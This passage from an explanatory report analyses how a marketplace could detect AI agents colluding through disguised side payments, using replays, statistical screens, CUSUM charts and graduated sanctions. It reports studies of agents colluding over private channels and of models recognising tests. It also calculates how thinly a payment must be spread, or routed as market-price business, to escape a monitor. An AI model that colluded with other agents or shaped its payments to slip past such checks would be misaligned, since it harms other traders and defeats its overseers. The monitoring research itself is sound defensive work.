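Before any payment, A's regret from skipping the tender is the $2,000 profit it gave up. Regret can therefore be used to measure the favor as well as to identify who benefited.

Nakamura and colleagues tested 19 models, giving two agents in each team a private channel. When the prompts also told the pair to maximize its own reward, the pair's advantage rose in 15 models, and the judge's score rose by at least one point in 15. Without that instruction, the advantage rose in 11 models, but the judge's score rose by at least one point in only two. An increase in 11 of 19 models is weak evidence of hidden collusion, because 19 coin tosses would give at least 11 heads about a third of the time.

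The better-supported lesson is that what agents say often differs from what they do. Changes in the judge's score correlated only weakly, and slightly negatively, with changes in the pair's advantage. Some agents planned to collude and then chose harmless actions, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". Similarly, in Tran and Yu's study, most of the pricing agents that wrote about price wars never started one.

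An agent can also receive an improper offer without accepting it. Some monitors use a probe, a small program trained to recognize patterns in a model's internal activity. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, tested such monitors on agents that refused instructions to collude. One published probe ranked a colluder above a refuser only 46% of the time, no better than chance. Another detector flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

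Mohsin and Rahman trained a better probe, which separated the two groups perfectly, but mostly by detecting the instructions in the agents' prompts. Without those instructions, it ranked the colluder higher only 61% of the time. A probe trained on agents that had chosen freely whether to join did so 73% of the time, so the decision seems to leave some trace. At a false alarm rate of 1%, however, this probe caught only 45% of attempts. If A offered B a deal and B declined, a probe could still flag B just for reading the offer.

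### What a replay needs

To run the replay, the investigator needs B's complete prompt and the same version of its model. If B's developer has since updated the model, the replay tests a different agent. The investigator must also simulate any tools B used, so that the replay doesn't place another order. B's principal controls much of this material, so a marketplace would have to require access to it in advance.

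The replay must also reproduce what B originally did. Denamganaï first reran the prompts unchanged, and the partner's most common choice matched the logged one in 84% of cases in the earlier markets and 92% in the later ones. Reproducing individual answers is harder when another company hosts the model. When Tran and Yu compared identical copies of their markets, models on their own servers gave the same answer in 94% to 98% of calls, compared with 23% to 45% for models accessed through OpenAI's service. This variation adds noise but doesn't bias the results in either direction, and the remedy is to compare many replays of each version instead of single answers.

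Suppose B accepts $5 in 80% of unchanged replays and the edit lowers this to 50%. The investigator would need about 40 replays of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the edit lowers acceptance only to 70%, the investigator would need about 290 replays of each version. These replays all concern a single purchase, so if B is suspected of rewarding A repeatedly, the investigator should replay several purchases.

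Finally, B must not behave differently because it recognizes a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites evidence that leading models can often tell a test from real use, but the studies it reviews disagree about how much this changes the models' behavior. Realistic material helps keep B from recognizing the test. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 showed signs of recognizing a test about as rarely in simulated deployments as in real use, and far less often than in handcrafted tests.

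A replay has the advantage of starting from a real prompt, but a careless edit can reveal to B that it is a test. If the investigator changes A's name in the offer but not in B's notes, B may notice the contradiction. If sellers normally prove their identity with signed credentials, A's replacement also needs valid test credentials, or B may refuse the deal for that reason alone.

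## How much a monitor misses when payments are small or look legitimate

An investigator can replay B's purchase only after something has flagged it. A price of $5 in a $2 market is easy to flag, but an overcharge of 1% is much harder because honest prices vary by more than that. Some payments don't affect the price at all.

### How many trades it takes to detect a small overcharge

Suppose honest prices vary around the benchmark with a standard deviation of σ, and B overpays A by δ on average, both as percentages of the benchmark price. The monitor averages the gap between price and benchmark over n trades. For an honest pair, random differences mostly cancel out, so the average gap is close to zero, with a standard deviation of σ/√n. The monitor can then find the sample size it needs in three steps:

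1. Set the false-alarm rate. To flag only 5% of honest pairs, the monitor flags an average gap above 1.645 × σ/√n.
2. Set the chance of detection. For an 80% chance, δ must exceed that threshold by 0.842 × σ/√n.
3. Solve for n.

n = ((z_α + z_β) × σ ÷ δ)²

Here z_α is 1.645 and z_β is 0.842, both from the normal distribution. If σ is 10% and the overcharge δ is 1%, the monitor needs about 618 trades to detect it. Halving the overcharge quadruples that number.

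The same formula gives the total overpayment that the monitor would catch with 80% probability. Over n trades worth v each, it is

n × v × δ = 2.49 × σ × v × √n

For trades of $100 each, the figures are as follows:

| Trades | Value traded | Average overcharge caught with 80% probability | Total overpayment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | $10,000 | 2.49% | $249 |
| 618 | $61,800 | 1.00% | $618 |
| 2,500 | $250,000 | 0.50% | $1,243 |
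| 10,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.25% | $2,487 |
| 14,500 | $1,450,000 | 0.21% | about $3,000 |

To stay below this level, B would therefore have to spread the $3,000 it owes A evenly over about 14,500 trades. Detection weakens gradually past that point, and the monitor would still have about a 55% chance of flagging the pair if B used twice as many trades.

Nuclear inspectors use a similar calculation. The IAEA, the international agency that checks whether countries divert nuclear material to weapons, calls the removal of small amounts that add up "protracted diversion". Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*, gives the smallest loss that inspectors could expect to detect as 3.29 × the relative measurement uncertainty × the amount of material processed. The factor of 3.29 is twice 1.645 and comes from requiring a 95% chance of detection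 with a 5% false-alarm rate. For the Rokkasho reprocessing plant in Japan, the physicist Marvin Miller assumed a measurement uncertainty of 1% and calculated a smallest detectable loss of 246 kilograms of plutonium a year, while the inspectors' goal was to detect a loss of 8 kilograms.

The smallest detectable loss grows in proportion to the amount processed in the inspectors' formula, but only with the square root of the number of trades in the table. The slower growth is much better for the monitor, but it depends on errors canceling out.

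### When the assumptions fail

The table assumes that the monitor knows the true benchmark price and the spread of honest prices, that the random differences are independent, and that it is watching only one pair. The first assumption matters most. The IAEA's glossary distinguishes random error, which shrinks as measurements accumulate, from systematic error, which repetition cannot reduce. If the benchmark itself has a typical error of τ, the smallest overcharge that the monitor can catch with 80% probability is

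2.49 × √(σ²/n + τ²)

If τ is only 0.5%, the smallest payment the monitor can reliably detect never falls below 1.24% per trade, however many trades it examines. Over 14,500 trades, the payments would have to total about $18,300 to be reliably caught, compared with $3,000 if τ were zero. Honest differences between pairs of agents, in bargaining skill or quality of service, also raise the detection limit because they don't average out over more trades.

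Some price screens compare what B pays A with what it pays other sellers, which cancels some of this error. Both averages then contain random variation, so detecting a 1% difference takes about 1,240 trades with A and as many with the others. The comparison still can't show whether B pays A more as a favor or for better service.

A Japanese fuel plant had a similar problem. According to Lyman, about 69 kilograms of plutonium were unaccounted for by 1994, probably because powder had stuck inside the equipment. But the instrument that measured this residue had an uncertainty of about 15%, or 10 kilograms, so inspectors could not rule out the loss of 8 kilograms, and more readings from the same instrument would not have settled the question. The operator eventually spent $100 million to clean out and replace equipment, which reduced the unexplained amount to less than 10 kilograms.

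Correlation between prices also limits what the monitor can learn. If the correlation between any two of the 618 prices is just 0.01, the sample gives only as much information as about 86 independent prices, and adding more trades could never raise that number above 100. A monitor that ignored the correlation would flag about 27% of honest pairs of agents instead of 5%.

A monitor that watches many pairs needs a stricter threshold. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it would flag about 500 of the pairs in a marketplace with 10,000 honest ones. To have only a 5% chance of flagging any of them, it must raise z_α from 1.645 to 4.42, and detecting a 1% overcharge would then take about 2,770 trades. The chance of detecting the $3,000 payment would fall below 80% once it was spread over about 3,250 trades, instead of 14,500.

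### Adding up the evidence as trades arrive

A monitor that waits for 618 trades before testing learns nothing in the meantime. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, updates a running total after every trade:

new total = max(0, old total + overpayment − k)

After each trade, the monitor adds any overpayment by B to a running total, or subtracts any underpayment, and then subtracts a fixed amount, k. The total never drops below zero, and the monitor raises an alarm when it passes a set level. Bourazas (2026) explains in *Statistical Process Control* that the best k is half the shift the monitor is meant to detect. For a 1% overcharge on $100 trades, k is 50 cents. If B overpays by $12, underpays by $5, underpays by $9 and then overpays by $8, the total goes to $11.50, $6.00, zero and $7.50. Honest trades lower the total by 50 cents on average, while trades with a 1% overcharge raise it by 50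 cents.

Testing successive batches of 618 trades would produce a false alarm about once in 12,360 honest trades. By a standard approximation, a CUSUM with an alarm level of $409 has the same false-alarm rate. The table compares how long each method takes on average when the overcharge begins at the start of a batch:

| Overcharge | Batches of 618 | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 770 trades | about 640 trades |
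| 5% | 618 trades | about 90 trades |

A CUSUM can also detect a shift much sooner than judging each trade separately. SigmaXL, a maker of statistics software, calculates that a CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation after 9.9 observations on average, compared with 43.9 for a chart based on individual observations.

*Online Diversion Detection in Nuclear Fuel Cycles via Multimodal Observations* (2016) states that CUSUM has the shortest worst-case expected detection delay when the distributions of honest and suspect data are both fully known. A monitor of AI agents will rarely know either exactly. If its benchmark is 0.5% too low, honest trades no longer pull the running total down, and false alarms occur about once in 1,770 trades instead of once in 12,360.

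Monitoring also involves a trade-off between speed and sensitivity. *Sequential test procedures for near-real-time accountancy*, which compares methods for nuclear plants, starts from the premise that no procedure can be both the most sensitive and the fastest. If B overpays for only 300 trades, the chance of an alarm during those trades is a better measure than the average delay before an alarm. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) analyzes CUSUM using this kind of measure.

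A running total helps only if someone keeps it current and acts on it. Lyman describes a leak at Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, that released solution containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium. The plant's accounting staff were the first to notice a discrepancy, in March 2005, eight months after the leak began. In 2001, the operator had described its near-real-time accounting as fully operational, but after the leak it said the system was designed to provide overall balances, not to track material as it moved.

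### Pooling trades by owner or model

Many pairs of agents will never reach 618 trades. If a pair trades 50 times a year, the smallest average overcharge that the monitor has an 80% chance of catching from a year of trades is about 3.5%. If B's principal runs 20 agents and each buys from A's principal 50 times, pooling the 1,000 trades lowers that threshold to 0.8%.

Pooling works if all 20 agents overpay. If only one does, the other 19 dilute its overpayment, and it would have to overpay by nearly 16% for the pooled test to have an 80% chance of catching it. The monitor should test both the pairs and the pool, with a stricter threshold to account for the extra tests.

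The monitor can also pool trades between agents that run on the same model to check whether they tend to favor copies of themselves. But shared pricing errors weaken this evidence, as they do in a benchmark, and a flag on the pool doesn't identify which agent made a payment.

### Business awarded at the market price

More data can't help a price test when the price is right. Suppose B needs 7,500 GPU-hours for its own work and can buy them from A or from another supplier, C, for $2 an hour. B chooses A because A stayed out of the tender. If an extra hour costs A $1.60 to supply, then

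hidden transfer = ($2 − $2) × 7,500 = $0

A's extra profit = ($2 − $1.60) × 7,500 = $3,000

A has received its full reward and C has lost the order, but B has paid nothing extra, because C would have charged the same. Screening for volume would find nothing either, since B needs the hours.

The $3,000 depends on A having spare capacity, so the monitor needs A's costs and utilization as well as its prices.

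Under American health care law, business of this kind can serve as a bribe. The federal anti-kickback statute forbids knowingly and willfully giving anything of value in return for referrals for services that federal health programs pay for. HHS OIG's *Contractual Joint Ventures* (2003), a bulletin from the US health department's inspector general, gives the example of a hospital that sets up a subsidiary to sell medical equipment to its patients. An existing equipment company runs nearly everything, although it could have sold to those patients itself, and the hospital keeps the remaining profit. The bulletin explains that "the opportunity to generate a fee is itself remuneration."

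In April 2026, the HHS inspector general confirmed that arrangements at fair market value can violate the anti-kickback statute, according to Faegre Drinker's *HHS Office of Inspector General Declares That Fair-Market-Value Transactions Can Be Kickbacks* (2026). McGuireWoods' *HHS Inspector General Reminder* (2026) notes that the statute's prohibition does not mention fair market value, and that liability depends on the facts and the parties' intent.

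Akin Gump's *OIG Joint Venture Advisory Opinion Does Not Consider Multiple Court Decisions* argues that, under several court rulings, companies should have a complete defense if they paid fair market value and had no wrongful intent. That defense also depends on intent, so the two positions are closer than they first appear. A fair price may be evidence of an honest deal, but neither side treats it as enough by itself.

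The 2003 bulletin lists signs of a suspect arrangement that don't depend on price. They include a business that serves only customers its owner already controls, an owner who takes little real risk, a partner who would normally be a competitor, payments that vary with the amount of business referred, and agreements not to deal with others. The inspector general warns that no single sign is decisive. For A and B, the monitor could check whether B moved its orders to A soon after the tender, whether A's share of those orders rises when A stays out of more tenders, and whether B asked anyone else for a quote.

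### Payments with the same pattern as honest trade

Every statistical test relies on some difference between honest trades and side payments. For any screen,

detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + D

where D is the largest difference between the probabilities that honest trades and side payments give to the same set of results. If the monitored variables have exactly the same distribution in both cases, D is zero. A screen that flags 5% of honest trades then flags 5% of side payments too, and collecting more of the same data doesn't help.

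A single trade with a 1% overcharge is hard to tell from an honest one. The best price test would flag it 6.1% of the time, compared with 5% for an honest trade. Repeated overcharges eventually become detectable because they raise the average price. Business awarded as a side payment at the market price may remain undetectable, since the orders can have the same prices, sizes and dates as they would have had anyway.

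Prices that just satisfy a rule can leave a pattern that a monitor could look for. In the simulation by Sugiura and colleagues, prices clustered at the limit when the coffee roasters traded at the highest price the accounting rules accepted.

If the trades contain no trace of a side payment, the monitor has to use other evidence. The tender records show that A didn't bid, and outcome screens may show that the customer overpaid. B's saved quotes, or a replay of its choice of supplier, may show why it chose A. People may also come forward, as they did in the stamp and lysine cases. Without such evidence, the monitor can't distinguish the payment from an honest order, so a clean screen is no evidence that A and B are innocent.

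### Narrower benchmarks, standardized goods and random counterparties

A marketplace can improve the monitor's chances by changing how agents trade. Better price estimates help a great deal because the required number of trades is proportional to the square of σ. If the monitor can explain enough of the ordinary price variation to reduce σ from 10% to 2%, it needs 25 trades instead of 618 to detect a 1% overcharge. The $3,000 would then have to be spread over about 364,000 trades of $100 before the chance of detection fell below 80%, provided that the benchmark was exact.

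Standardized goods make such benchmarks possible. The IAEA's glossary gives an expected measurement uncertainty of 0.2% for uranium enrichment plants but 25% for separate waste storage. Its inspectors also sort material into groups that are as uniform as possible before sampling. A marketplace could define a standard GPU-hour, with a fixed processor, delivery time and guarantee of availability, and price any extras separately. This would reduce the random variation and the error in the benchmark. It would not help a monitor flag B's order at $2, because that price was already right.

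Random assignment of counterparties does keep B from using that order to reward A. Suppose five sellers offer the standard hour at $2, and the marketplace divides B's 7,500 hours among them by lottery in many small orders. A receives about 1,500 hours and makes a $600 profit, but it would have made the same profit if it had competed in the tender. To give A an extra $3,000 of profit, B would have to order about 37,500 more hours at a cost of $75,000, far more than the $10,000 that A's absence from the tender is worth to B.

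Randomly assigning a sample of orders to sellers improves the test, even when agents negotiate their own prices. If B chooses its sellers, it may send all its urgent orders to A, which would make A look expensive for an honest reason. Random assignment spreads urgent orders evenly across sellers on average, so a remaining price gap must come from something else, such as A's service or a favor.

The lottery works only if agents accept its results, so the monitor should also record refusals. If B cancels 2 of 50 orders assigned to A and 15 of 50 assigned to other sellers, chance would produce a gap that large in A's favor less than once in 1,000 cases. But B may have found A more reliable, which the monitor can check against delivery records.

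## False alarms and the cost of blocking legitimate exchange

A monitor that lowers its thresholds to catch smaller payments also flags more honest trades. If side payments are rare, even an accurate screen will produce mostly false positives. Suppose a marketplace handles 1,000,000 trades, including 1,000 disguised side payments, and its screen catches 90% of the payments and wrongly flags 1% of the honest trades:

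| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 disguised payments | 900 | 100 |
| 999,000 honest trades | 9,990 | 989,010 |

Only 900 of the 10,890 flags, or about 8%, are right. In general,

share of flags that are right = πr ÷ [πr + (1 − π)f]

where π is the share of trades that are side payments, r is the share of those that the screen catches, and f is the share of honest trades that it flags. If side payments were ten times as common, 48% of the flags would be right. With the original 1,000 payments, the monitor would have to cut f from 1% to 0.09% to make half of its flags right.

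Published accuracy figures can therefore mislead. *Hybrid Quantum Algorithms for Trade Surveillance Analytics* (2026) reports a model that caught 60% of suspicious accounts and flagged 15% of honest ones. Half its alerts were right, but 20% of the accounts in that synthetic test were suspicious. If only 0.1% had been, about one alert in 250 would have been right. Some monitors also flag far more than 1% of honest activity. In Denamganaï's experiment, an AI message reader flagged nine of ten honest markets.

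For payments this rare, *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) evaluates a screen with measures that include the number of alerts per 10,000 transactions (about 109 in the example above) and the share of real cases among the highest-scoring transactions. The second measure suits a marketplace whose staff can review only, say, 500 trades a month.

### Testing thousands of pairs at once

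A monitor that tests thousands of pairs of agents needs a false-alarm rate stricter than 5% for each pair. The simplest way to set this rate is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. This keeps the risk of even one false alarm below 5%, but it misses many real payments.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the share of flags that are false. Suppose a monitor tests five pairs, and the probabilities of getting results at least as extreme by chance are 0.1%, 1.2%, 2.5%, 30% and 70%. To keep false flags to 5% on average, it takes these steps:

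1. Sort the results from least to most likely.
2. Compare them in order with limits of 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%.
3. Find the last result that is within its limit, and flag that pair and all those before it.

The monitor flags three pairs. The Bonferroni method would flag only one, because its limit is 1% for every pair. Both methods need correct input probabilities, so neither can correct for a wrong benchmark price.

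### Weighing a false alarm against a miss

The right threshold depends on what the monitor does next. If p is the probability that a trade is a side payment, acting against it risks harming an honest agent with probability 1 − p, and doing nothing risks a miss with probability p. The monitor should act when

p > cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

Suppose an undetected side payment does $10,000 of harm. If a needless inquiry costs $200, an inquiry is justified when the chance of guilt is above 2%, so an 8% chance is enough. If wrongly expelling an agent costs it $100,000 in lost business, expulsion is justified only when the chance of guilt is above 91%.

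More evidence can help close that gap. Suppose the monitor also checks whether the seller in each flagged trade recently stayed out of a tender that the buyer won. If this is true of 80% of the side payments but only 2% of the honest trades, the check leaves 720 side payments and about 200 honest trades flagged, so 78% of the remaining flags are correct. That is still too low to justify expulsion. The calculation also assumes that the price screen and the tender check make independent errors, but a busy month could cause both a high price and a missed tender.

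### Honest reasons for odd flows

Many honest trades look like hidden transfers when measured against a going price of $2 per GPU-hour:

| Reason | Example | Apparent transfer | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulk discount | A buyer gets 20,000 hours at $1.70 | $6,000 to the buyer | The seller offers everyone the same discount |
| Urgency | A buyer pays $6 for 500 hours to avoid a $6,000 penalty | $2,000 to the seller | The customer's contract sets the deadline |
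| Long-term contract | A buyer pays the agreed $2 for 5,000 hours after the market falls to $1.40 | $3,000 to the seller | The parties signed before the price fell |
| Sharing idle capacity | A company lends a partner 1,500 hours overnight for free | $3,000 to the partner | Both principals approved it, and the meter shows idle processors |
| Poor bargaining | A buyer pays $2.50 for 1,000 hours | $500 to the seller | The buyer overpays other sellers too |

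Poor bargaining is the hardest of these to document because no written agreement records it. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar et al., 2026) tested how well AI agents use what they know about the other side. Two copies of the model Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date and warranty. Each copy had its own priorities, and in some versions of the experiment one or both received a ranked list of the other's. The researchers ran 100 negotiations per version and repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1.

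Knowing what the buyer wanted didn't help the seller. When only the seller had this information, the buyer's average result rose from 0.65 to 0.72, on a scale where 0 is the point of walking away and 1 is the ideal deal. The seller's average fell from 0.45 to 0.40, though chance could explain a drop that small.

Reasoning logs showed that the agents often understood the other side's priorities but tended to make concessions without getting anything in return. When an agent moved toward what it thought the other side wanted, its gain on its own top priorities was typically near zero or negative. Sellers that gave up their preferred car model or interior got about the same price as sellers that didn't. Requiring agents to state what they wanted in return for each concession didn't make the deals more efficient, and it raised the share of informed pairs that failed to agree from 13% to 20%.

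A monitor that treated every unreturned concession as a favor would have flagged many of these sellers, although nobody had asked them to reward the buyer. As with prices, the monitor should compare an agent's concessions with those the agent makes to other partners when it has the same role. It should also record the first offer, because the final price followed it closely and depended little on how much either side cared about price. A high price after a high first offer may just result from weak bargaining. Both models date from 2025 and the study covers only one kind of purchase, so a monitor would need to measure how agents in its own market bargain.

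### What money-laundering alerts turn up

Banks have screened payments on a large scale for decades, and few of their alerts lead to a report. Danmarks Nationalbank's *Data-driven effort strengthens the fight against money laundering* (2021) found that only about 5% of the alarms at a large Danish bank in 2019 ended up in a report sent for further investigation. *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a US banking lobby group, found that participating banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or about one for every 25 alerts. At the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of those reports led to follow-up inquiries from law enforcement.

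These are imperfect measures of false alarms. An alert that a bank dismisses may still involve a crime, and a report doesn't prove one. Bank lobbyists also have an interest in showing that the rules are wasteful.

Low yields aren't inevitable. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) describes a system for finding money mules, people who move criminals' money through their own accounts. In one month of live use, over 89% of its alerts were useful, compared with 61% under the bank's old rules. However, a system can achieve a high yield by flagging only the obvious cases, and yield doesn't measure how many mules it missed.

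*Project Hertha*, a simulation by the Bank for International Settlements Innovation Hub and the Bank of England, allows a fuller assessment because its designers knew which accounts were illicit. About 1% of the 1.8 million accounts were. When each bank flagged the riskiest 1% of accounts using only its own data, the banks found 44% of the illicit accounts, so more than half of the accounts they flagged were legitimate. Adding findings from the payment system, which has data on transfers between banks, helped them find 12% more illicit accounts without flagging more accounts overall. Better data can therefore reduce both misses and false alarms.

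Ranking alerts also saves work. The Danish study found that the bank could have dropped the 27% of alarms with the lowest risk scores and kept 99% of the cases that went on to further investigation.

### How heavy penalties bury useful reports

US banks and other businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to the *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) from FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects the reports. Investigators seem to use these reports more to build cases than to find new ones. Of the investigations that the IRS's criminal division opened that year, 11.7% began with a report from a bank or other business, but 88.6% had at least one such report connected to the main subject.

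When banks file more reports of suspected money laundering, the government can get less information. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) explains this with a model in which a bank is fined for failing to report money laundering but not for reporting an honest customer. The bank can't convey in a short report how strongly it suspects a customer, so the government sees only whether it filed one.

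As an invented example, suppose a bank handles 10,000 transfers, of which 100 are money laundering. Its monitoring flags 90 of those and 990 honest transfers. Filing a report costs $50, and the government discovers and prosecutes one in ten unreported cases.

| | Chance of laundering | Fine above which the bank reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1,080 transfers with a warning | 8.3% | $6,000 |
| 8,920 transfers without a warning | 0.11% | about $446,000 |

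With a fine of $100,000, the bank reports only the transfers with a warning, and 8.3% of its reports are right. With a fine of $1 million, it reports every transfer, so only 1% of its reports are right and the government learns no more than if the bank had reported nothing.

Takáts recommends lower fines and possibly a fee for each report, so that banks also pay for false alarms. In the 2006 version of the paper, Takáts noted that fines and reports had risen in the United States while money-laundering prosecutions had fallen. That fits the theory, but prosecutions can fall for other reasons.

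Evidence from Italy is less worrying. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) found in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* that banks filed more reports after inspections, and that the increase wasn't limited to low-quality reports. This is consistent with the theory, which also predicts that some pressure is useful. Italian banks may not have reached the point where more pressure does harm.

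If a marketplace fined principals for every side payment their agents failed to report, the agents would have reason to report everything, and filing reports would take them almost no effort. A small charge for each unfounded report would help, as long as it didn't discourage honest witnesses.

Banks can also avoid penalties by refusing whole groups of customers, which is called de-risking. If a bank earns $100 a year from a customer and spends $150 reviewing that customer's alerts, it saves money by closing the account, even if every alert is false. De Nederlandsche Bank, the Dutch central bank, warns that the fight against financial crime must not lead to general restrictions on financial services, which can hurt ordinary people too. A marketplace could make the same mistake by banning every agent that runs on a model known for poor bargaining.

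### What four restrictions would cost

The value of a trade is the gain it creates, which is what the goods are worth to the buyer minus what they cost the seller. Suppose a marketplace handles 10 disguised payments a month, each doing $10,000 of harm, along with these honest trades:

| Honest trades | Gain from each | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 small | $100 | $800,000 |
| 1,500 large | $400 | $600,000 |
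| 500 urgent | $1,200 | $600,000 |

The operator considers four rules. A ban stops all trade. A cap on transfers halves the size and gain of every large trade and prevents six of the ten payments. A delay holds every trade for a day while the monitor screens it, which makes urgent trades worthless and reduces the gain from the others by 1%. A review holds only the trades that the monitor flags.

The delay and the review both use the earlier screen, which flags nine of the payments and 100 honest trades. Each inquiry costs $200, and the reviewers initially make no mistakes.

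| Rule | Cost | Harm prevented | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | $2,000,000 | $100,000 | −$1,900,000 |
| Cap | $300,000 | $60,000 | −$240,000 |
| Delay for all trades | $635,800 | $90,000 | −$545,800 |
| Review of flagged trades | $27,940 | $90,000 | +$62,060 |

Only the review is worth its cost, although more than nine in ten of its flags are false. It would still break even if the reviewers recognized three of the nine payments. The figures exclude deterrence, which would favor every rule.

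AI reviewers could reduce the $200 cost, but they can also make decisions worse. Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, gave an AI investigator 60 uncertain cases from a synthetic payments dataset, half of them fraudulent. The investigator could see the original screen's score, the accounts involved and similar past cases. It was right 65.0% of the time, while flagging every case that scored at least 0.5 was right 71.7% of the time. The investigator overruled that rule eight times and was wrong in six, each time with a coherent explanation. Sixty cases are too few to rank the two methods reliably, but a marketplace should test its reviewers on cases with known answers before relying on their decisions.

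### Matching the response to the evidence

Idowu and colleagues recommend closer scrutiny when confidence is low, restrictions when it is higher, and sanctions when it is highest. Exclusion can also come in stages, from fewer trading partners to a temporary suspension to a permanent ban for serious or repeated violations. They warn that overly aggressive sanctions could make agents avoid legitimate cooperation.

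The threshold rule shows where each response might begin if a missed payment does $10,000 of harm and the response would prevent it:

| Response | Cost to an honest agent or the monitor | Minimum probability of a side payment |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for quotes and the reason for the trade | $200 | 2% |
| Hold an urgent trade for a day | $1,200 | 11% |
| Restrict the pair's trading for a month | $5,000 | 33% |
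| Expel the agent | $100,000 | 91% |

If a flagged trade has an 8% chance of being a disguised side payment, the monitor should ask about it, but should let an urgent trade go ahead first.

A safe harbor is a class of trades exempt from investigation by the monitor, such as those below a certain size. Raising the limit can remove a lot of work. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported that doubling the dollar thresholds for bank reports would have cut reports of large cash transactions by 65% and suspicious activity reports by 21% in 2018.

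In the example marketplace, exempting small trades would remove about 80 of the 100 false alarms and save roughly $16,000 a month. The exemption would be worthwhile if it let through no more than one additional $10,000 payment a month. The ledger should still include exempt trades so that the monitor can add up what each pair of agents exchanges over time.

Pre-approved terms, such as a published discount schedule or an advance pricing agreement, take more work to set up than a safe harbor, so they suit partners that trade often. Neither approach can rule out that one agent gave another its business at the market price as a reward. Graduated responses are still needed for trades outside the agreed terms and for evidence other than price.

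### When strict limits are worth the cost

In the example marketplace, a ban would prevent one more side payment than the review but cost about $1.97 million more. The ban would be the better choice only if a single missed side payment did more harm than that.

Banning trade between two agents can be justified when a disguised payment between them could cause severe harm. Suppose an agent inspects the control software for a power grid, and a payment from the software's supplier could lead it to approve a fault that causes a $50 million blackout. The inspector and the supplier also trade with each other 50 times a year, with a gain of $200 per trade. If one such trade in 1,000 is a disguised payment and screening misses 10% of those, the expected harm from missed payments is $250,000 a year, while banning the trades would cost at most $10,000. The actual cost is probably lower, because the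 inspector can probably buy what it needs elsewhere. The ban costs little because it covers only one sensitive relationship.

A monitor should tolerate some misses when most of the value comes from exchange and a missed payment does limited harm. US regulators are moving in this direction for banks. Under a rule FinCEN (2026) proposed in April, regulators could take certain actions against a bank with a properly established anti-money-laundering program only for the most serious failures in carrying it out. A program could count as effective even if it didn't stop every minor misuse, according to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*.

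The same reasoning applies to the tenth payment in the example marketplace. If the monitor could catch it only by flagging 3% of honest trades instead of 1%, the extra inquiries and delays would cost about $52,000 to prevent $10,000 of harm. It would be cheaper to compensate the victim whenever such a payment was later discovered.
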